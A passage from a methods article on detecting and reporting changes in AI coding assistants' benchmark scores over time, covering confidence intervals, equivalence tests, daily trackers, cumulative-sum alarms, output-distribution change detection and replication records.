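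A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results covered 52,104 attempts by 26 agents. It used a task-clustered bootstrap and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%. It could not distinguish between the two agents in 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. The agents in places 5 to 13 were all within 5 points of each other. Among all 325 possible pairs, 23% could not be distinguished.

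Treating the attempts as independent would have halved the width of the intervals, because there were only 89 tasks and each agent's repeated attempts at a task gave fairly consistent results. Neighbouring models on other leaderboards can also be hard to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of 15 neighbouring models, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library, reports that a third of the neighbouring gaps in one public comparison were not significant after correction.

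These results are about which agent would do better on similar tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty in a retest on the same 89 tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's official intervals because they cover only variation between runs, but those intervals are appropriate if the only question is whether the score on those 89 tasks changed.

The reanalysis also compared scores for the same model in different harnesses:

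| Model | Harnesses | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 |

Most of these gaps are larger than the gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but this does not prove that the harness matters more than the model. Sorting puts similar scores next to each other, and the best and worst of four harnesses are far apart partly by chance. The table still shows that an unnoticed change of harness between tests could easily produce the 4-point drop in the worked example.

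### "No significant difference" is not "no change"

In a small retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in the first run and 8 of the same 18 in the second. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. But only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same both times, and the Bonett–Price interval for the change in rejection rate runs from −34 to +24 percentage points. The retest is therefore consistent with a stable model, a large improvement or a large decline.

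A high p-value can mean that little changed or that the test was too small to tell. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for programs with proofs of correctness, reports no detectable difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing proofs (p = 0.45), but adds that this does not show the models are equivalent. The unresolved pairs on Terminal-Bench can't be assumed equivalent either.

To show that a product has stayed about the same, the tester needs an equivalence test. It reverses the burden of proof, so that the tester has to rule out a change large enough to matter:

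1. Before the first date, choose a margin. This is the smallest change worth detecting, as in the planning stage, and here it is 5 points.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and separately whether they rule out a rise of 5 points or more, each at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that the scores are equivalent within the margin only if both tests succeed.

Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

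In the worked example, the 90% interval for the adjusted change is −4.8 to +1.8 points. This is just inside the 5-point margin (p = 0.04), so the tester may conclude that the product changed by less than 5 points relative to the control. With a 3-point margin, the equivalence test would fail, and the tester could claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

For the unadjusted change, the 90% interval is −6.3 to −1.7. The score fell, but the drop may be more or less than 5 points. In a much larger experiment, a change can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, meaning it is real but too small to matter.

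Someone who would act only on a decline can skip the test for a rise. In either case, picking a margin of 5 after seeing −4.8 proves nothing. Showing equivalence also takes more data than many testers expect. With the noise in this example, if the product hasn't changed, a tester needs about ten runs per date for an 80% chance of confirming that any change is smaller than 3 points.

### The order in which to rule out causes

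Once the score has clearly changed, the tester can look for the reason, preferably starting with causes that would distort all later comparisons and that the tester can check without the provider's help. There may be more than one cause, so the tester should recalculate the change after each correction and then look for causes of only the change that remains.

1. Chance. Calculate the paired interval, corrected for the number of comparisons. If it includes zero, there may be no cause to find, and the next step is an equivalence test or more runs.

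2. Missing answers. Compare responsiveness, timeouts and refusals on the two dates. If 65 of the 1,000 April attempts had come back empty at random, an unchanged product would have scored 58% instead of 62%. A well-tuned test doesn't remove this problem: the errors that remain in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench are mostly refusals and answers that exceeded the length limit.

3. The test. Go through the earlier procedure for keeping the test unchanged, then look at the control. In the worked example this step deserves the most attention, because the control may have fallen too.

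4. The harness and its settings. Compare the recorded versions and settings, and check whether the drop also appears through the API. If the old version of the harness still runs, use it for a few April runs.

5. The provider's servers. Repeat the test on other days and, if possible, through another host, and check an older snapshot from the same provider. A drop that disappears after a week was probably a temporary fault. Repeated daily testing is better at finding when it began.

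6. The model's weights. Look up the model ID behind the name on each date. If both versions are still available, a paired difference between interleaved runs of the two is direct evidence that the new version performs differently in that setup.

If the provider has withdrawn the old version, or says that the ID never changed, the tester can complete the last step only by ruling out other causes. The tester can then report how large the drop was and that none of the checks explained it. This doesn't show that the weights changed, because a hidden change in the provider's software would produce the same result.

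## Watching a service day by day

Comparing March with April can show that a service changed, but not on which day, and it can miss a fault that began and ended in between. Some testers therefore monitor a service continuously. One way is to repeat a small coding test every day and track the pass rate. Another is to check only whether the model still gives each answer as often as before, which is much cheaper but doesn't measure the quality of the code.

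### Marginlab's daily coding test

Marginlab, a company independent of the AI providers, runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, according to Scale Labs. Marginlab built the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes the method. Marginlab uses the ordinary command-line version of Claude Code instead of its own harness, so the results reflect what users get. It records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls along with the pass rate, and pools the results by week and by month.

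A single day's score is very rough. Marginlab treats the 50 attempts as independent tosses of the same weighted coin. At a pass rate of 56%, the 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.138, or 13.8 percentage points,

so an unchanged assistant could score anywhere from 42% to 70%. In spring 2026, Marginlab's thresholds for a significant change were 13.8 points for a day, 4.8 points for a week (350 attempts) and 2.3 points for four weeks (1,400 attempts). The formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points for the longer periods, so Marginlab must calculate those slightly differently.

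The daily margin of 13.8 points is wider than it needs to be. The formula assumes a new sample of tasks every day, but Marginlab reuses a curated set, so the margin only needs to cover random variation between attempts at the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to 1.5 × √10, or 4.7 points, on 50 similar tasks. That gives a margin of 9.3 points. This narrower margin doesn't account for date effects, though, and it applies only to those 50 tasks.

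### The alarm of January 2026

At the end of January 2026, Marginlab's tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4 points over the previous month. In a discussion of the result on the forum Hacker News, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team said that the harness had a fault from January 26 until Anthropic removed it on January 28.

That fault can't explain the monthly figure. For two bad days to lower a 30-day average by 4 points, the pass rate on those days would have to fall by 4 × 30 / 2, or 60 points, which is impossible from a starting level of 56%. If the fault affected three daily runs, each would have to fall by 40 points, and the daily chart would have shown pass rates of about 16%. A more plausible loss of 10 points for two days would lower the monthly average by only 0.7 points.

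Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, argued in the discussion that much of the movement could be noise, since Marginlab ran only 50 tasks, once a day. Press would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaged the scores, which would shrink the daily margin of error to between 1 and 2 points. Marginlab's developers put the API price of their 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150, though they used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At that API price, Press's design would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a smaller project, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

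Press's criticism applies more to the daily swings than to the monthly fall. Thirty days at 50 attempts a day give 1,500 attempts, as many as the smaller of Press's two designs would collect in one day. With that many attempts, a fall of 4 points is between 2 and 5 standard errors from zero, depending on how precisely Marginlab knew the earlier score and whether the calculation allows for the tasks being fixed. So the score on these tasks probably fell, but nobody has published a cause for most of the fall. New releases of Claude Code are one possible cause, because the tracker always uses the latest release and Anthropic's best model, according to qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This suits users, most of whom also update, but it mixes the effects of changes to the harness with those of changes to the model.

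Press also said that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation. Others replied that this was a reason to measure the variation, because worse code at busy hours is a problem for users whatever the cause. Both points are fair, as long as the tracker counts server errors separately from wrong code.

### What the trackers showed later in 2026

In spring 2026 the tracker missed a real decline. On April 6, a user who had noticed worse results from Opus 4.6 pointed out in another discussion on frontpage that Marginlab's status was "Nominal". Anthropic later confirmed that changes to Claude Code had made it worse during those weeks.

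One day's status doesn't show what the tracker displayed throughout March and April, but the tracker could easily have missed the problem. A benchmark without hour-long breaks doesn't trigger the memory bug, and the lower default effort may have lowered scores by less than Marginlab's weekly threshold of 4.8 points.

By June 2026, Brown had published a longer series on the same benchmark in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. In the first two weeks of each version, the median pass rate was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. The score later fell to about 52%, and Brown, whose company sells access to many competing models, concluded that Claude Code was drifting down.

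The evidence for that conclusion is borderline. The 52% is the latest day's score, and if Brown also used 50 tasks a day, the margin around 65% is 13.2 points, about the size of the fall. Brown describes the whole last week as low, which would be stronger evidence, but gives no average for it. The earlier rise of 11 points is too large to be noise in two weeks of results. Brown attributes the rise to the model, but Opus 4.7 also had a higher default effort setting in Claude Code, and a tracker that uses the defaults can't separate the effect of the model from that of the setting.

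### False alarms

Daily checks add up to false alarms just as many comparisons on one date do. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^30 = 79%.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study of five common methods for monitoring machine-learning systems, warns that small error rates can add up to so many alerts that people stop taking them seriously. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The study found that this correction reduces false alarms but often makes real changes harder to detect. Under Marginlab's formula, correcting for 30 days would widen the daily margin from 13.8 to 22 points, and few real faults are that large.

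The 79% figure is too high for Marginlab's own daily threshold. If the day-to-day standard deviation is 4.7 points, a margin of 13.8 points has a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4% a day, or 10% a month. That low rate is accidental, and the same wide margin means that a lasting fall of 5 points would rarely set off the daily alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart handles small lasting changes better, because it remembers the previous days. Each day, the tester adds the shortfall below the usual score to a running total, after subtracting a small tolerance, and never lets the total go below zero:

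total today = max(0, total yesterday + (baseline − score today) − tolerance).

Good scores on other days mostly cancel out chance shortfalls. A real decline keeps adding to the total, which eventually passes a limit and sets off the alarm. Testers often set the tolerance at half the change they want to detect.

Suppose that the baseline is 56%, the standard deviation of a daily score is 5 points, and the tester wants to detect a fall of 5 points. The tolerance is 2.5, and the tester sets the limit at 25. In this invented series the assistant gets worse on day 5:

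| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 58 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 50 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 16 | 17.5 | 23 | 26.5 |

The alarm comes on day 11, although no single score was more than 10 points below the baseline. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from day to day, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects a lasting 5-point fall after about 10 days on average. Checking each day's score separately, with a threshold that gives equally few false alarms, would take about 52 days to detect the same fall.

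The chart needs an accurate baseline. If the true level was 53.5% all along and the tester set the baseline at 56%, false alarms would come about every 38 days. Thirty days of scores would estimate the baseline to within about 2 points, so a tester should collect at least that many before switching the alarm on. The tester also has to collect a new baseline after every deliberate change, such as a new model or task set.

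The website AI Stupid Level uses a closely related test, the Page–Hinkley test, which compares each day's score with the average of all days so far instead of a fixed baseline. The site tests 25 models through their APIs and runs separate detectors for each model's coding, reasoning and tool use, 75 in all. If these were ordinary tests at the 5% level, they would produce nearly four false alarms a day. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) gives the tolerance as 0.01 and the limit for coding as 0.30, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. After 50 days of steady scores, a detector with these settings would take about nine days to detect a sudden 5-point fall. A very slow decline might never trigger it, because the average falls along with the scores.

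To detect sudden collapses, the site also sends each model two short test problems every hour and compares results from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the week before. Its operators tested this check by inserting 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 into past data. It caught all of them, typically within four hours.

On November 8, 2026, none of the 75 detectors had fired. Five days later, AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported no sustained decline in that model either. These results make a large, lasting fall on the site's tasks unlikely. But the coding test has only seven tasks, each attempted seven times every four hours. If a fault breaks one task in ten, there is a 48% chance that it will affect none of the seven, and repeating them doesn't change that. The site also tests models directly rather than through products such as Claude Code, so it would have missed the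 harness faults of spring 2026.

### Comparing outputs instead of grading them

A cheaper way to monitor a service is to check for small shifts in the model's token probabilities. Changing the weights or serving software usually shifts these probabilities on every prompt, so the test prompts can be short and unrelated to programming.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a formal test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Answers from the same service at an earlier date can be used instead of the trusted copy's. In the main experiments, the researchers had the model continue the first 100 characters of each of 25 Wikipedia passages ten times, for up to 50 tokens each time.

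To compare two continuations of the same passage, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The statistic, a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average match within the first set + average match within the second set − 2 × average match between the sets.

If two March texts match in 12 positions on average, two April texts also match in 12, and a March text matches an April text in only 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To find out whether 4 is unusual, the tester shuffles the texts between the two months many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 4 or more.

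In simulations, the test detected open models that had been compressed or watermarked (given a hidden pattern in their choice of words) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

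*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect compression in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The statistic could also be large for two copies of the same model running on different serving software. Before relying on the test, a tester should try it on two samples from the same week to see how often it gives a false alarm.

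Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, requires the model's weights. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among the local ones under the local model's probabilities. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test suits audits of open models, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run it on those companies' closed models.

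### Tracking the probabilities themselves

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use these to monitor a service with a prompt of one letter, "x", and an answer of one token. They repeat the request, average the log-probability of each possible token, and calculate

S = average over tokens of | average log-probability before − average log-probability after |.

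In the two answers compared earlier, "know" and "have" swapped places as the most likely token. The log-probability of "know" fell from −0.698 to −0.763 and that of "have" rose from −0.823 to −0.763, so S for these two tokens is about 0.06. Rounding alone caused that shift, so the method needs repeated requests and a shuffling test like the one above.

On a set of deliberately small changes to five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, meaning a changed model got a higher S than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. Model Equality Testing reached 0.670 on the same set. Log-probability tracking could often detect the change from a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for hourly answers to the 25 Wikipedia prompts.

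The researchers then watched 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. To keep false alarms rare, they counted a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are public. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the alarms were correct.

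The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the model's answers to prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the answer to such a prompt can vary between requests, and a tiny change in the weights can make it the same every time. To find these prompts, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then send five prompts three times each at every check.

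Three tosses of a fair coin all come out the same a quarter of the time, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. But the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers on all five coin-toss prompts is 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000. In tests on altered open models, the method had an AUC of 0.9. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 real endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them: on January 29, 2026, the provider redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a larger one.

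Testers often can't set the temperature to 0 on current commercial assistants, which is a problem for this method. It can also fail when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

A method from October 2026 avoids both obstacles. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, wanted to catch relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models, when they secretly supply a cheaper one. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, so the counts act as a fingerprint. The tester compares the counts for each question with those from a trusted source, which gives five p-values, and combines them with the Cauchy combination test. In its simplest form this is

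T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p_j))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

Small p-values dominate the combined result. For example, 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 combine to about 0.005, so one question that clearly separates two models is enough to tell them apart, even if the other four questions don't.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report high detection rates when one model fully replaced another. They estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and it ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 cents. A tester who has stored fingerprints of other models can also estimate which one the relay supplied. Someone watching a provider directly could use the fingerprint from the first date as the reference. However, the published detection rates are for swaps between different models, and a minor update would be harder to detect.

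| Method | What the tester compares | Requests per check | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Matching tokens in short texts | 250 | Some number formats, such as 16 instead of 32 bits |
| Log-probability tracking | Average log-probabilities of the first token | 10 in the benchmark, 24 in live monitoring | Services that don't return log-probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts | First tokens at temperature 0 | 15 | Fixed temperature, hidden reasoning |
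| Fingerprints | Choices from short lists | 250 | A changed setting can look like a new model |

### Why changed outputs need not mean worse code

These statistics measure how much two sets of outputs differ, so they don't show whether a change is an improvement or a decline. Together AI's redirection replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one, so users may well have got better code, though not from the model they had asked for.

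A detected change can also be too small or too superficial to matter. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been an adjustment to the table that turns the model's output into text, because the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities didn't. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues don't try to distinguish new hardware or serving software from new weights. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the settings made the test reject some models that were in fact the same.

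Gao and colleagues tested the link to programming accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The statistic accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between pairs of services (R² = 0.392). When the outputs differed a lot but accuracy barely differed, both services were often failing nearly every problem in different ways. A large shift is therefore a reason to test the code, but a poor estimate of how much the pass rate has changed.

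Unchanged outputs don't guarantee unchanged code either. A test of the first token can miss a change that only makes answers shorter. A provider could also hide a change by recognising the fixed prompts and sending them to the old model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first alarm that leads to closer investigation. A tester could check the outputs through the API every day, run a small coding test through the product, and keep a cumulative-sum chart of the test's pass rate. If either check raises an alarm, the tester can run the full coding comparison on new dates. That comparison should exclude the days that set off the alarm, because the tester noticed them only because they were unusual, and they would exaggerate the change.

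## Reporting a result that others can repeat

When a tester reports that an assistant's score has dropped 4 points, other people will probably try to repeat the result. Whether they can depends on what the tester recorded and on what counts as repeating it.

### Same code, same score or same conclusion

The strictest aim when repeating a test is to get the same code, character for character. A looser aim is to get the same score within a margin chosen beforehand. The loosest is to reach the same conclusion, for instance that one assistant solves more tasks than another, even if both scores have changed. A result can meet one of these aims and miss another. For example, Copilot scored 100% on breadth-first search in both trials, but its programs were quite different.

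| What the tester used | Same code | Same score within a margin | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product, such as Claude Code | No | Only while the product stays the same, which outsiders cannot fully check | Likely if the effect was large |
| Dated snapshot through an API | Not reliably, even at temperature 0 | Usually, until the provider retires it | Usually, until the provider retires it |
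| Downloaded weights | Possible with the same hardware, special serving software and tools that respond identically | Yes | Yes |
| Retired model | No, but anyone can regrade saved code | Only by recalculating it from saved outputs | By reanalysing saved outputs, or by testing a general claim on another model |

Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the software behind a model changes. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, point out that a fingerprint can reveal a change but customers can't use it to request the earlier version. A tester who uses downloaded model weights can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same file.

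Open weights help others repeat a result only if someone keeps a copy. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open models through one commercial host in May and June 2026. On July 15 the host withdrew four of them. People with the weights could still run those models, but not on the servers Sarkar had measured. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) recommends archiving the weights with the manuscript. That isn't possible for commercial models, which made up 77.7% of the model citations it counted.

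### What happened when researchers reran published studies

The most direct evidence comes from Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They collected 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences of 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could get only five of the 18 to run. They reran one study 15 times and the other four 30 times each, sometimes using only part of the original experiment. They counted an original value as reproducible if it lay within the middle 95% of the results from their reruns.

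| Subject of the study | Original values compared with the reruns | Verdict | Cost of the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | From Python, 79.9% correct originally, 45.6% to 55.3% in the reruns | Not reproduced | $450 |
| Summarising code | No value in range | Not reproduced | $30 |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 values in range | Not reproduced | $30 |
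| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds in range | Partly reproduced | $36 |
| Parsing log files | 25 of 32 in range | Partly reproduced | $40 |

None of the five studies matched completely, but the test for a match was stricter for stable measurements than for noisy ones. In the study of security flaws, one precision score varied from 50% to 82% between reruns, so the original 75.2% counted as a match. In the log study, an original score of 0.857 counted as a failure because the reruns gave 0.862. A margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points, would have held both studies to the same standard.

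The translation result is different because the original score was 24 points above the best rerun, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a version and build the environment in which the translated programs ran. Either choice could have lowered the score. The paper's description was therefore not enough to reproduce the result, though the original measurement may still have been correct.

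Rerunning the code-summary study changed its conclusion as well as its scores. The original paper proposed adding information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java, but for Python and PHP it produced worse summaries than the simpler prompt.

Better records could have prevented most of the failures among the other papers. Thirty-five of the 85 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. Eight didn't say which model they had used. Among the 18 that looked complete, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified software package versions, with six papers each. Model retirement, the only cause specific to commercial models, affected five papers according to the table of causes, though the text says "at least four".

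A later replication went much better. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated a 2025 study of which kind of feedback best helps a model repair faulty Python code. They had the original tasks, faulty programs and grading scripts, and used two of the original five models. GPT-4o repaired an average of 55.6% of the programs, compared with 56.4% originally, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%. Test results were again the most helpful feedback overall.

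Individual results changed more than the averages did. One of GPT-4o's scores was 6.9 points lower in the replication than in the original study. Lalonde and colleagues call such differences normal for language models, but their comparison tables give no margins of error, so readers can't check this. Every time the original study removed part of the prompt, the score fell, but three of the four removals raised it in the replication. Lalonde and colleagues conclude that prompt changes make only a moderate difference, which fits both sets of results. The original results also suggested that every part of the prompt helps, but the replication did not reproduce that finding.

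The replication team had to leave out one experiment entirely. It used 100 tasks drawn at random from 230, and the original authors had not published their tests or said which 100 they used. A short list of task names would have solved part of the problem. Anthropic also deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the replication, so the team had to finish its runs with that model before it became unavailable.

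In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, without rerunning the experiments, for problems such as missing code, unclear licences and unnamed software versions. Only 13.3% had none of these problems. Of the papers from 2025, 40.8% lacked version information for a model, dataset or software package.

Some conferences award badges to papers whose code and data pass a review, but a badge is a weak guarantee. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of the badged papers from 2025 were missing version information. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later.

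### What to record

Baltes and 21 colleagues agreed on a set of reporting rules, which they last revised in June 2026. The rules separate what a study must report from what it should report. The table compares these rules with what a retest across dates needs.

| Record | Why it matters | In the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID, as the service returned it | An alias can lead to a new model | Exact model name and version required |
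| Harness name and version | An update can change the score with the same model | Tool version required |
| System prompt, task prompts, tools and configuration files | Wording and format affect the answers | Prompts required, with exceptions for confidential material; full configuration files recommended |
| Effort and temperature | Providers change the defaults | Required if the researcher set them, recommended if left at the default |
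| Date and hour of every attempt | A fault may last only hours | Date of the study required |
| Memory, processors and time limits | Tight limits cause crashes and timeouts | Hardware or type of cloud service required when the study measures speed |
| Version of the task set and its tests, with the task names | Repairs to tasks change scores | Benchmark version and any modifications required |
| All raw outputs and logs | Others can regrade them after the model has gone | Recommended |
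| Failures by type | A missing answer is not a wrong answer | Recommended |

The guidelines cover many kinds of research, and a retest needs more detail than they require on several points. A single date for the whole study is too vague to match against a provider's incident log, because a fault's effect can change by the hour. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour and far fewer at other times. The record therefore needs more specific times, including the time zone.

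Reports should be required to include raw outputs, because they are the one item that nobody can produce again. Sarkar saved 293 outputs from a study of how consistently models describe the structure of a prompt, and could use them to check the study's claims after half the models were no longer available. The claim about which model was least consistent held up, since that model ranked last in 99% of resampled datasets, but it was uncertain which model was most consistent. The study did not test coding, but saved outputs allow the same kind of check on coding results.

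Sarkar also found that the rules of the analysis need recording. The study had repeated some measurements without stating which repeat counted. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models, and the overall share of perfectly consistent results was 28% under one and 20% under the other. An earlier version of the study had called two families of models inaccessible, but Sarkar withdrew the claim because the most likely cause was a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own software. Jarmak, who reviewed 164 scholarly works on coding agents and related systems, likewise found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, and readers can't see this in a log that records only "fail".

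The model ID should come from the service's reply, not from the tester's script. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of advice on dementia care, lists one of its four models as "mistral-large-latest". The authors acknowledge that the names in their files don't prove which version was running at the time, so later researchers can't tell which model gave the answers.

### What a leaderboard discloses

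Artificial Analysis publishes much of this record for its coding index, including the number of attempts, the AI graders and a history of every version. When Terminal-Bench 4.1 came out with corrected grading tests, the company regraded the outputs it had saved instead of running every agent again.

The index also has rules for refusals. If a provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to ten times before scoring it zero. If the model refuses and the attempt ends there, Artificial Analysis scores it zero without retrying. Another tester who counted the first block as a failure could get a lower score from the same system. Some agents respond to a refusal by switching to a different, often weaker model, and the index scores the finished attempt like any other. Testers need to record the model ID for every request, because a single ID for the whole study can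 miss a switch halfway through a task.

Artificial Analysis explains on its methodology page how it calculates the score, but the page gives neither margins of error nor the dates of the runs, and the code-writing tasks are private. Readers therefore can't repeat the whole test or tell from that page whether a 2-point lead is larger than the noise.

AI companies' own reports, such as Anthropic's on SWE-bench Verified, also give part of the setup, but anyone repeating a score would still need the exact harness, prompts and limits.

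### The same result, reported badly and well

Here is the invented retest from the section on testing two dates, as a tester might announce it:

> The assistant has got worse at coding. It solved 62% of our tasks in March and only 58% in April.

A fuller report of the same result, with invented details added, could read:

> On March 10, 2026, version 3.1 of the assistant passed 62.0% of 1,000 attempts (200 tasks, five attempts each). On April 14, version 3.2 passed 58.0% on the same tasks. Both tests used high effort, and the service returned the same model ID for every request. The score fell by 4.0 points (95% interval: 1.2 to 6.8). This interval applies only to these tasks and ignores differences between days. The assistant returned no code in 25 attempts in March and 28 in April. A control model with fixed weights fell by 2.5 points. Relative to the control, the assistant fell by 1.5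 points (95% interval: from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 2.4). These results do not show whether the assistant or the test changed. The accompanying files contain the prompts, machine limits, time of each attempt, outputs and verdicts.

The longer report makes a weaker claim but is more useful, because readers can see that missing answers explain almost none of the drop and that the harness changed between the dates. If version 3.1 still runs, anyone can test it again to find out whether the update matters.

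### Questions for judging a claim

The same records help a reader judge someone else's claim that an assistant has got worse:

1. Which model ID did the service return on each date? If the claim gives only a product name, the provider may have openly replaced the model.
2. Were the harness version, prompts and effort the same? If not, the claim is about the whole product and may say nothing about the model.
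3. How many runs were there, on how many dates, and how wide is the margin? One run per date can't support a claim about a few points.
4. Did the tester use the same tasks, tests and machine limits, and regrade the old outputs?
5. How many attempts crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal?
6. Did a control model's score fall too?
7. Why did the tester choose these dates? Someone who starts measuring after an unusually bad week will probably see an improvement, and someone who starts after a good one will probably see a decline.

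A claim can be true even if an answer is missing. A user's complaint with no numbers can be right, as complaints about Claude Code were in spring 2026, but it is a reason to run a test, not a measurement.

When a study reportedly "failed to replicate", the reader should first find out whether the assistant produced different code, the score changed or the conclusion changed. Different code is normal. A different score means little unless the second team used the same model version and setup, and allowed for noise in both results. A reversed conclusion is more serious, though the original may still have been correct for a model that no longer exists. Anything the second team had to guess or rebuild could have caused the difference. If the team had to guess or rebuild a lot, it is fairer to say that the result "could not be tested" than that it "failed".

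### Does this cost too much?

The strongest objection is the cost of repeated runs, which depends on the kind of test. Repeats are cheap when a model writes one short answer per task. Four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran cost between $1 and $1.33 per repetition, and the translation study cost $30. Rerunning all five cost about $586 in total. Lalonde and colleagues paid about one Canadian cent for 50 Java repairs by the small model GPT-4o-mini.

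Agents cost far more, because they make many requests per task. One of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined can cost up to $600 per run. At API prices, Marginlab's daily coding test would cost $2 to $3 per attempt. At that price, the assistant's 2,000 attempts in the invented retest would cost $4,000 to $6,000, and nine runs of 500 tasks on each side of a comparison would cost $18,000 to $27,000. Baltes and colleagues also warn that repetition uses more energy and that expensive methods shut out poorer institutions.

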